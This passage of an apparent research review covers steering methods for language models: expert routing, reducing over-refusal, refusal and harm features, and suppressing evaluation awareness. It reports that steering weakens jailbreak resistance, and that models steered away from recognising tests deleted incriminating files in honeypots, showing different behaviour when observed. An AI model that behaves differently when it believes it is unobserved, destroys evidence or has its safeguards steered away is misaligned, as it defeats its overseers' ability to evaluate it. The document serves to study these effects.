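To test control over format, Athmaram and colleagues took prompts ending in the colon of a Python type annotation and forced them onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. Without steering, the model wrote types such as "int", and digits made up 8.7% of the characters. Steering raised that share about ninefold, to 79.2%. The researchers emphasize that this is 44 times the 1.8% on the random path, but that ratio is larger partly because the random path itself cut the share of digits to about a fifth of normal. The intervention easily passes a causal test, though it produced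 digits, such as "188108824081", rather than times.

To test control over topic, they built a religion path from Chinese tokens and measured its effect on English words, so that the path couldn't succeed just by making its own tokens more likely. They steered 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The religion path made English religion words 7.1 times as probable as the random path did, and 12.4 times as probable on a second list of words that wasn't used in the design. Its effect was also larger than that of each of 30 other random paths. A money path made money words 3.6 times as probable as the random path did, but it did no better than the random path on a second list.

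The religion result looks less specific when compared with the paths of other concepts, which are a stricter control than a random path because tokens actually follow them. Relative to the random path, the religion path raised the log-odds of religion words by 2.59 (multiplying the odds by 13). The nature path also raised them, by 1.67 (multiplying the odds by 5), while making nature words less likely. The law path raised the log-odds of religion words about as much as those of law words. Some of the effect may therefore come from forced paths favouring religion words in general, although the religion path still had the largest effect on them.

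Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six did not respond. The researchers tried to explain this by how distinctive or rare each concept's words are, but neither predicted which concepts would respond, so an engineer would have had to try each path to find out.

### Why a more probable word may never appear

The religion and money paths both changed the probabilities much more than they changed the text. On the money path, money words made up about 1% of the words the model wrote, no more than on the random path.

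Athmaram and colleagues suggest that once the model has written a digit, having it in the text makes another digit more likely, while topic words don't make further topic words more likely. They tested this by steering only some of the 12 tokens in each continuation.

| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| The first only | 0.21 |
| The first four | 0.60 |
| All except the first four | 0.41 |
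| All | 0.79 |

If all four steered tokens had been digits and the other eight had stayed at the normal rate, the share would have been about 0.39 (4/12 + 8/12 × 0.085), assuming tokens are equally long. The actual share was 0.60, which indicates that the model kept writing digits after the steering stopped and is good evidence that digits reinforce themselves. The researchers report no equivalent test for religion or money words, so the other half of the explanation is a hypothesis.

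The size of the probabilities may be enough to explain this result. The average probability of religion words rose from 0.0012 to 0.0083 per token. If the model sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of at least one religion word in 20 tokens would rise from about 2% to 15% (1 − 0.9917²⁰). If it always wrote the most probable token, the text might not change. Steering raised the log-odds of religion words by about 1.9, but giving them an even chance would have required a rise of 6.7. The clock-time path could raise the probability of its tokens to more than 0.4, enough for the model to start writing them.

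In Phi, too, a large change in the logits left most of the plus and minus signs unchanged. Readers can infer little about the text from a ratio such as 7.1 unless the researcher also reports the starting probability.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by inserting one religion word into the text, stopping the steering, and checking whether further religion words become more likely. If they do, the topic can reinforce itself too, and the path was just too weak to start it.

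### The choice of expert and its weight

At a bias of 6, the target expert already had the highest score at every steered layer. Raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. Since the top expert was the same in both cases, most of the increase must have come from its larger gate weight.

In normal use, the highest-scoring expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has a weight of about 0.42, but the bias raised the target's weight to about 0.96. Ordinary text seldom produces this mix of experts, so the steered layers' activations may be abnormal, as with many patches. It is also possible that promoting any expert this strongly would have had the same effect. The researchers addressed both concerns for the religion path by using matched random experts and setting the target's weight directly.

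| Religion experts | Compared with | Probability of religion words | Probability on the second word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bias | Random experts that are active equally often | 3.7 times | 7.4 times |
| Full bias | Random experts with equally large outputs | 6.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Weight set to 0.42 | Unsteered model | 3.45 times | 2.91 times (not significant) |
| Weight set to 0.42 | Random path | 3.91 times | not given |
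| Weight set to 0.125 | Unsteered model | 0.95 times | not given |

The matched experts are a good control because they rule out the possibility that any frequently used or large-output expert would have favoured religion words as much. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the choice of expert determines the direction of the effect and the weight determines its size.

The experiment supports a real effect at weights not far above normal, but it doesn't establish one at the natural weight of 0.42. The researchers set the weights before the model rescaled all eight to add up to 1, so the target received about 0.55 instead of 0.42, and 0.27 instead of 0.125. Steering worked at 0.55 but not at 0.27, and the natural weight falls between them. Even at 0.55 the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 9.82 times the unsteered probability.

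### Removing an expert, and trying other models

Forcing the model to use a path shows that the path can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it when writing about religion on its own. To test for reliance, the researchers removed one target expert at a layer where the model had selected it by itself, and compared this with removing a matched expert from outside the path. On 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts about religion, removing the target lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than the control did. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. For clock times, the model was already 99.98% certain, which left almost no room to measure a fall.

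This result is not evidence that the experts are unnecessary, because redundancy or self-repair could hide their contribution. Removing the whole path at once, with an equally long matched path as a control, would be a much stronger test.

The method also worked unevenly on three other models. The table shows how many of six concepts had their own path, and compares the probability of religion words under the religion path with their probability under a random path.

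| Model | Experts selected per token | Concepts with their own path | Effect on religion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

These figures don't support Athmaram and colleagues' claim that steering works where a concept has its own path. Every concept had its own path in OLMoE, where steering hardly worked, while only half did in Qwen1.5-MoE, where it worked better. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, religion words were five times less probable with the religion path than with the random path.

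Steering had little effect on OLMoE partly because of how it calculates gate weights. The selected weights normally add up to about 0.4, but the bias raised the total to 0.98, which made the experts' combined output much larger than usual. With the total this high, the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. When the total was held at its normal value, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Even then, the religion path made religion words slightly less probable than in the unsteered model, though more probable than the random path did.

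The unmodified OLMoE also still assigned the text very low probability. Keeping the normal total reduced the average surprise of the clock-time continuations from 8.6 to 5.9 nats per token, compared with 0.8 for normal continuations. A score of 5.9 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.3%, compared with 45% for normal text. Anyone who wanted to use such an intervention would have to check what else it had damaged.

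### Promoting experts to get better answers

Digits and religion words are convenient for experiments, but an engineer is more likely to want accurate or faithful answers. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) look for experts that are used at different rates in paired inputs showing opposite behaviours, then activate or deactivate those experts while the model generates text. In tests on six models and 11 benchmarks, they report gains of up to 27% in faithfulness, which roughly means keeping to the information in the prompt.

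Selecting experts by how often they are active is observational, so the causal evidence has to come from the gain from the intervention. That gain shows that the intervention can be useful. To attribute it to the selected experts, one would also need to activate and deactivate the same number of random experts, matched for how often the model normally uses them, and compare the results.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, claim large gains in accuracy. They first use gradients to estimate which tokens in a subject's questions matter most to the model's predictions, and call these domain-specific. They then score each expert by

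P(expert is active | subject) × [P(domain-specific token | expert) − P(common token | expert)]

Finally, they multiply the routing weights of the highest-scoring experts by a constant, usually between 2 and 5. On four science and mathematics subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, average accuracy rose from 81.7% to 83.3% in an instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B, from 63.4% to 67.1% in gpt-oss-20b, and from 69.8% to 84.4% in gpt-oss-120b.

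Their main comparisons are with the unmodified model, a rival steering method and fine-tuning, not with random experts, which weakens their answer to the question in the title. Accuracy in mathematics rose in all ten models when they promoted a single expert in each, and they take this as evidence that mathematics experts exist. But promoting a random expert might also have raised accuracy, for instance by changing how long the model reasons before it answers.

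The chemistry results for gpt-oss-120b are a specific reason for caution. The unmodified model scored 50.2%, the rival steering method 78.0%, fine-tuning 79.8% and expert promotion 79.2%. Three very different interventions thus produced almost the same gain of 28 to 30 points. A likely explanation is that a simple problem, such as unfinished or badly formatted answers, lowered the baseline score and each intervention happened to fix it.

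The choice of settings is another problem. Do and colleagues compared different numbers of experts in gpt-oss-20b on the biology questions from the benchmark they also use to report their results.

| Experts promoted | Accuracy in biology |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% |
| 5 | 73.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% |
| 20 | 78.7% |
| 30 | 77.4% |
| 50 | 74.1% |

The headline result for biology, 78.7%, is the best of five settings, three of which made the model worse. It came from using 20 experts with a multiplier of 5. With 20 experts and a multiplier of 0.1, which should weaken the supposed biology experts, accuracy was 77.0%, also above the baseline. If the experts were improving the answers through their knowledge of biology, weakening them should have lowered accuracy.

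Tests on other benchmarks at least partly avoid the problem of choosing settings on the reported questions. Accuracy rose on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in every subject and model. Some of these gains were very small, such as the 5.3-point gain in biology for each version of Qwen3-30B, which is one more correct answer out of 19. The gains in gpt-oss-20b were much larger, at 17 to 37 points, and it would be worth repeating that test with random experts.

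### Ordinary steering can disturb the routing

A steering vector added to the hidden state also changes the router's scores, so it can unintentionally send tokens to different experts. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why steering methods designed for ordinary transformers often fail in mixture-of-experts models. In Mixtral, four such methods had an average success rate of 9.5%, which rose to 51.8% when the researchers forced the model to keep the routing of the unsteered run. This is a good causal test of the explanation because only the routing differed.

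Their own method removes the disturbance at its source. If R is the router's matrix and Q is an orthonormal basis for its rows, they replace the steering vector u with

u' = u − QQᵀu

The result satisfies Ru' = 0, so adding it leaves every router score at that layer unchanged. The method divides the hidden state as Ye and colleagues proposed, but steers with the part that doesn't affect routing. Later layers could still amplify the change enough to alter routing, so at selected layers the method also restores the router scores from an unsteered run.

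Steering with the routing protected raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 41.0% to 58.6%, averaged over six models. An existing steering method without this protection reached only 42.2%, but it also calculated the steering vector differently. With the routing protected, a simple difference of averages reached 46.5%, so about 12 of the 17.6 points came from using a more elaborate vector. Zhang and colleagues don't report how that vector performs without the protection.

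They also used the method to change facts from CounterFact. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. However, the share of related facts for which the model still preferred the right answer fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. ROME's edits to GPT-J lowered a similar measure by only about 4 points. The vector seems to have promoted the new answer almost regardless of the subject, so the edit passes a causal test but fails a basic safety test. Keeping tokens on their usual experts evidently doesn't prevent large side effects. To find out how much it contributes to the successes, the researchers would need to test each type of vector with and without it, at the strength that works best for each.

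## Fewer needless refusals: what safety tests find after a steering success

Language models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as a request to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce this over-refusal, but the needless refusals closely resemble the ones developers want to keep. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that steered models answered more harmless requests, mostly kept their general abilities and usually still refused plainly harmful requests. However, they gave more harmful answers when the request came with a jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's safeguards.

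### Three checks for side effects

Goyal and Daumé call an intervention specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. They check this in three ways:

- **General specificity** covers unrelated abilities. They measured fluency and accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- **Control specificity** covers closely related behaviour that should stay the same, in this case refusing harmful requests.
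- **Robust specificity** covers the same related behaviour on changed inputs, in this case harmful requests with a jailbreak in front.

Of the 12 earlier studies reviewed, eight had checked general abilities, two had at least partly checked related behaviour, and none had checked related behaviour on changed inputs.

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of finding a direction. One used a difference of averages, and another used the weights of a linear probe. ReFT-r1 and a "supervised steering vector" trained the direction. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, takes a direction for needless refusals, subtracts part of what it shares with justified refusals, and ablates the result.

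For the other four methods, the researchers tried to protect the safeguard by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of good behaviour. They also picked the dose that gave the largest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. They made this choice using plainly harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so the related-behaviour check was close to the test they had already used to pick the dose.

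The table gives each model's score before steering and the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 55 (−8 to +3) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
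| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 62 (−29 to −1) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 49 (−8 to +2) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 29 (−1 to 0) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

The gains were often larger on a harder set of harmless requests. Partial orthogonalization raised the share of these requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 43% to 100%.

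Safety on plainly harmful requests fell significantly in only four of the 20 combinations of model and method, by 7 to 10 points. In a test that combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, safety fell in all 20. Llama 3.1 8B's score dropped from 55 to between 25 and 36, which Goyal and Daumé describe as a loss of 35–55% relative to the score before steering.

The supervised vector in Qwen caused the only significant loss of general ability, lowering MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Gemma's result is less reassuring than it looks, because 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Gemma also scored 0% on GSM8K before steering, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. When the researchers marked the format more leniently, the steered and unsteered versions performed comparably.

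### Why a capability benchmark can miss the failure

Suppose a model refuses whenever a single internal score is above zero. A plainly harmful request scores 4, the same request with a jailbreak scores 1, a harmless request that sounds alarming also scores 1, and an ordinary question scores −4. Steering that subtracts 1.5 from every score makes the model answer the alarming but harmless request, as intended. The model still refuses the plainly harmful request, which now scores 2.5, and still answers the ordinary question. But it also answers the harmful request with the jailbreak, which now scores −0.5.

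MMLU contains only the equivalent of ordinary questions, so a model could lose its refusals entirely and keep the same score. Adding plainly harmful requests fixes only half of this problem, because the test would still lack the altered forms of those requests, for which the model's refusals are fragile. In the example, plainly harmful requests are so far above the threshold that the model still refuses them after a moderate push.

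Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they plotted Qwen's layer 20 activations along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly harmful ones did. They suggest that any method relying on these directions may struggle to keep the safeguard. This explanation is plausible, but a plot of two dimensions out of thousands can't show that jailbroken and harmless requests are inseparable in the full activation space.

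A trade-off along one score also can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B became more cautious about harmless requests but less cautious about disguised harmful ones. With the supervised vector, the model answered 22% of the harder harmless requests, down from 43%, yet its safety with jailbreaks fell by 19 points. Some of the safety loss may therefore come simply from disturbing the activations. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reports that even steering in random directions can weaken a model's safeguards.

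Goyal and Daumé compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results can't separate these explanations. A better comparison would adjust steering, random directions and a prompt until each made the model answer the same number of harmless requests, as nearly as possible, and then measure safety with jailbreaks.

Training on harmful requests paired with refusals gave little protection. For the difference of averages in Llama 3.1 8B, safety under jailbreaks fell by 28 points with or without these examples. The supervised vector lost less safety with them in all four models, but in three of the models it also became much less effective on the harder harmless requests. Including jailbreaks when choosing the direction or dose might help more, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not carry over to new attacks.

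### The same pattern in reading a passage

Goyal and Daumé found a similar failure in a task unrelated to refusal. Models sometimes ignore a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 US college basketball championship may answer Arkansas, the real winner, even though the passage names Duke. The researchers steered models towards the answer in the passage.

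In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 35% to 52–57%. Without a passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points. With a passage on the same topic that didn't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell from 46% to 21–25% in Llama and from 14% to 1–4% in Gemma.

Steering probably made the models rely more on whatever passage they received, relevant or not. This resembles the intervention on sign errors, which acted on minus signs rather than on mistakes. A test without a passage couldn't have revealed the problem, because the model had no passage to rely on.

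### Strengthening refusal can damage other abilities

An earlier study had the opposite aim and found a different side effect. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active while the model refused one dangerous request. This narrowed the candidates to fewer than 100. They then clamped candidates at a high value and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently.

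The table compares two clamp values against a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | No intervention | System prompt | Feature clamped at 10 | Feature clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
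| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering unsurprisingly made the model refuse more harmless requests. Its loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model had refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than any other.

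The drop in accuracy may not come from refusal itself. When the researchers clamped a feature that made the model discuss Western philosophy, accuracy sometimes fell even further. For instance, the steered model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that clamping a feature strongly can lower accuracy even when the feature is unrelated to refusal, although one comparison feature isn't enough to establish how common the effect is. Refusal steering also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

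The system prompt prevented more multi-turn jailbreaks than either clamp value and barely affected accuracy, but it stopped fewer single-turn harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as doubtful, so the model would answer ordinary questions without steering.

Capability benchmarks detected the damage in this study but not the weakened safeguards in Goyal and Daumé's. An engineer who strengthens refusal needs to test the model's abilities and its responses to harmless requests, while one who weakens refusal needs to test the safeguard on difficult inputs.

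### Safety features that also affect the language

Side effects can also appear in behaviour that standard safety checks don't cover. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for autoencoder features whose activity predicted harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They then removed five of these "harm features" while the model wrote and checked whether it still answered in the user's language.

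They also measured beforehand how similar the harm features' decoder vectors were to those of features that identify the language of a prompt. For a set A of five harm features and a set B of five language features, the overlap is

overlap(A, B) = average over a in A of [ highest cosine similarity between a and any b in B ]

If the highest similarities for the five harm features are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.4. Removing harm features with a high overlap should disturb the language more.

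Removing harm features lowered the share of harmful answers to Hindi prompts from 27% to 8% in Llama, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 11% to 8% in Gemma. Llama and Qwen, with overlaps of 0.52 and 0.54, often stopped answering in Hindi, while Gemma, with an overlap of 0.04, mostly kept answering in Hindi. But the intervention reduced Gemma's harmful answers much less, so Gemma may have kept answering in Hindi because the intervention had a weaker effect on it.

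A test on Llama with new prompts largely avoids this problem, because harmful answers fell by about 7 points in every language.

| Language | Harmful answers before and after | Overlap | Language shift | Highly fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.2% → 5.1% | 0.18 | 0.04 | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 20.9% → 13.6% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 28.5% → 21.7% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 80.4% |
| Vietnamese | 26.5% → 19.6% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 80.0% |

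The overlap correctly predicted the order of the languages for fluency. It also predicted their order for the language shift, except that it swapped Chinese and Vietnamese. This is encouraging for forecasting, because the overlap can be computed from the autoencoder's weights once the features have been chosen. However, the test covered only four languages in one model, and English may be more robust because the model was trained on more of it.

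Upadhyaya and Sikdar's most direct evidence comes from changing which features they intervened on. When they replaced Vietnamese safety features in Qwen with Chinese ones, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, and harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6%. When they repeated the experiment at the same layer with features that overlapped little with language, the share of lines in Vietnamese changed by only about 1 point, and harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%. Choosing features less entangled with language therefore kept about 60% of a small safety gain and avoided nearly all of the drop in Vietnamese.

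The safety gains may be overstated because the researchers told the language models judging the answers to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. An intervention that damaged the model's writing could therefore appear to make it safer. Counting only fluent answers, before and after the intervention, would show how much of the gain remains. Removing five random features would show how much of the language shift comes from disturbing the activations in general.

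### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Evaluators also use steering in safety tests to see whether a model's conduct gets worse. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes an attempt to measure this difference.

Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic steered the model away from each vector at every token and compared its behavior with the unsteered model's.

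The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table compares the results with those from two other tests and from the older Claude Sonnet 4.

| Evaluation | Unsteered model says it is a test | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, recognition suppressed | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
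| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Every vector made the model less likely to say that a honeypot was a test, but most led to misconduct in only 1–5% of cases or in none. Suppressing some vectors also made the model behave worse across 50 longer audits, in which another model played out a scenario over several turns. When it behaved worse, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognizes tests, but that it still behaved at least as well as its predecessor.

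### What the random features rule out

As a control, Anthropic repeated the honeypot experiment with ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen vectors. The random features reduced the model's talk of being tested by less than the chosen vectors did, and they caused no misconduct. In the audits, the strongest effects of the chosen vectors also clearly exceeded those of random features. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any sufficiently strong steering makes the model misbehave.

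The control leaves several possibilities open. If one feature in ten could cause misconduct at this strength, ten random draws would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The evaluators also adjusted the strength to get the largest visible effects without garbled text, and the 8–9% is the highest result from 14 vectors. A vector that caused misconduct in one of 100 cases is hard to distinguish from one that caused none.

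The random features also don't match the four vectors from contrasting prompts, which Anthropic left at different lengths and which produced some of the clearest results. In one honeypot, for example, steering away from "testing" and towards "conversation" led the model to delete incriminating files it otherwise refused to delete.

Even a random control of the right size can't show why a chosen vector works. A direction that represents test recognition might also encode part of the model's ethical restraint, much as the harm features encoded information about language. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Goyal and Daumé's results are a reason to take the possibility seriously, since their steering weakened a safeguard they had tried to preserve.

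Subtle damage could have the same effect. Anthropic excluded garbled answers, but a model can write fluently and still reason less well, as Phi-3 Mini did. In the file-deletion case, the steered model acted without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning. In the financial-crimes test, where the model seldom mentioned a test, the same kind of suppression caused no misconduct. This is some evidence against general damage, but that scenario might not have led to misconduct anyway.

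Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour when it wasn't being steered. It used 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned the test so often that too few other answers remained. Among answers that didn't mention a test, feature activity predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. The features may therefore play some part in the model's normal behaviour, though they explain little of the variation in it.

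### Later models and an independent approach

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Suppressing test recognition modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real settings than in tests. Alternatively, it may recognize misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. It would then do the same in real settings, and suppressing that check would remove a working safeguard.

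A lack of change is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reads the Opus 4.6 results as showing that steering mainly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and had less effect on its unspoken recognition of tests. If so, good behavior under steering doesn't show how the model would act if it believed the situation was real.

The question is becoming more pressing because, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments without access to the models' activations, but they can study the method on their own models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when they are under evaluation. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so they can check whether suppressing its recognition of tests brings out that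 behaviour. If it does, and random vectors of the same size don't, the method has passed a check against a known answer. A second group of models, trained to behave well whether or not they suspect a test, would show how often the same steering causes misconduct unrelated to test recognition.

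## Forecasting an intervention from a small trial dose

Goyal and Daumé found the weakened safeguards only after steering the models and testing them with jailbreaks. Testing every component and dose this way takes a lot of computation, so a forecast that lets researchers rule out poor interventions early would be useful. In the most direct comparison so far, a trial at a low dose greatly improved forecasts of steering's effects, while measures of how clearly a direction carries information barely improved them.

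### One vector, opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed why an average effect poorly predicts the effect on a particular input. They steered two chat models along differences of averages on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions or personality. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. They called the slope of a line fitted to these points the question's steerability.

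The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the intended answer. The average slope can still be positive, which makes steering seem to work. For example, if the slope is 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is 1.

Some of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

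The two models responded similarly to the same datasets, unlike the five models in the study of sign errors. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work when the researchers added new instructions, though usually less well. A trial can therefore help predict the effect on new inputs, but one that uses only a few inputs can miss those on which the effect reverses.

### Measuring the target and the damage together

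Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested which measurements forecast the effect of steering on a particular piece of knowledge. They built 3,000 records from nine public question sets. Each record has its own steering directions, which the researchers found from 6–13 statements of one answer and 6–13 statements of another. It also has three kinds of test question:

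- **Target probes** ask about the same fact in other words.
- **Neighbour probes** ask about closely related knowledge.
- **Ability probes** ask about unrelated general knowledge.

For every probe, the researchers compared the model's log-probabilities for two given answers:

margin = log P(desired answer) − log P(other answer)

Averaging each log-probability over the answer's tokens kept long answers from being at a disadvantage. A positive dose should enhance the target answer, and a negative dose should suppress it. On the other probes, a large enough fall in the margin counts as damage.

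To decide what counts as a large change, the researchers steered the model with random directions and set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting changes. In their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, the thresholds were 0.175 for the target, 0.157 for neighbouring knowledge and 0.125 for general ability. A dose is "clean" if it moves the target past its threshold in the intended direction without damaging neighbouring knowledge or general ability beyond theirs.

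These are small changes. A shift of 0.175 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' per-token probabilities by about 1.19, which will often be too little to change which answer is more probable.

### One record, step by step

The record Jing and colleagues describe in full comes from a chemistry question. Carbon-13 nuclei start fully polarized and relax with a time constant of 5.0 seconds, and the model must calculate how long they take to reach twice their equilibrium polarization.

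1. The researchers found a direction from statements that the answer is 72.0 seconds and statements that it is 56.6 seconds, with 72.0 as the desired answer.
2. The target probe asked the question in other words, with the same two answers.
3. The neighbour probe asked for the time constant, with 5.0 and 10.0 seconds as the answers.
4. The ability probe asked whether a statement about motion was Newton's first or second law.
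5. The researchers steered along the difference of averages at layer 11, at doses of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 in both directions.

A dose of −0.25 lowered the target margin past its threshold without any damage, so the record includes a clean dose for suppression. No positive dose enhanced the answer enough, and a dose of +0.5 damaged neighbouring knowledge. A researcher who tried only +0.5 would have seen the damage and missed the clean dose.

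The desired answer also appears to be wrong. The equilibrium polarization is about 1.22 × 10⁻⁵, so the standard formula gives 5.0 × ln(1 / (1.22 × 10⁻⁵)), or about 56.6 seconds. We can still use the record to test whether steering moves the margin, but here suppressing the desired answer favours the correct one. In an expert check of 108 records, 11 had a serious fault, and removing them hardly changed the main results.

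### How often random directions succeed

Jing and colleagues call each combination of record, direction and layer a path. A path reaches the target if a dose of 0.25 or 0.5, in either direction, moves the margin past the threshold. The table shows results for the best of the located directions at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. The researchers tested the two larger models on 500 of the records, and they scaled the doses to the size of each model's activations.

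| Model | Target reached, random | Target reached, best | Clean dose, random | Clean dose, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.5% | 13.1% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8.6% | 32.0% | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 10.6% | 21.4% | 9.8% | 20.6% |

In Qwen3-1.7B, random directions reached the target 9.5% of the time and the best located direction reached it 13.1% of the time, a ratio of about 73%. The random rate is close to 10% largely because of how the threshold is defined, with about 5% of random directions crossing it each way. The difference of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.9) is therefore more informative than the ratio. Location mattered much more in the other two models.

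The located directions were no safer than random ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best direction damaged neighbouring knowledge on 8.5% of paths, compared with 8.2% for random directions, and none of the differences in damage was statistically significant. Clean doses were also easy to miss, because 76% of the paths with a clean dose along a located direction had only one among the six doses tested.

### What the trial dose adds

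The researchers then trained models to forecast eight outcomes, such as reaching the target or damaging neighbouring knowledge, at doses of 0.25 and 0.5. They first used the unsteered margins and basic details, such as the layer and subject, as inputs. They then added localization measures, such as how well the direction separates the two sets of statements, and finally the changes in all three kinds of margin at doses of −0.1 and +0.1. The table gives the AUROC on new records, averaged over the eight outcomes.

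| Model and number of records | Margins and basic details | Plus localization measures | Plus trial doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 0.686 | 0.688 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 500 | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 500 | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.805 |
| Ministral-3-3B, 500 | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.801 |

Localization added at most 0.022, while the trial doses added at least 0.16. The forecasts were about as good for question sets and subjects left out of the training data.

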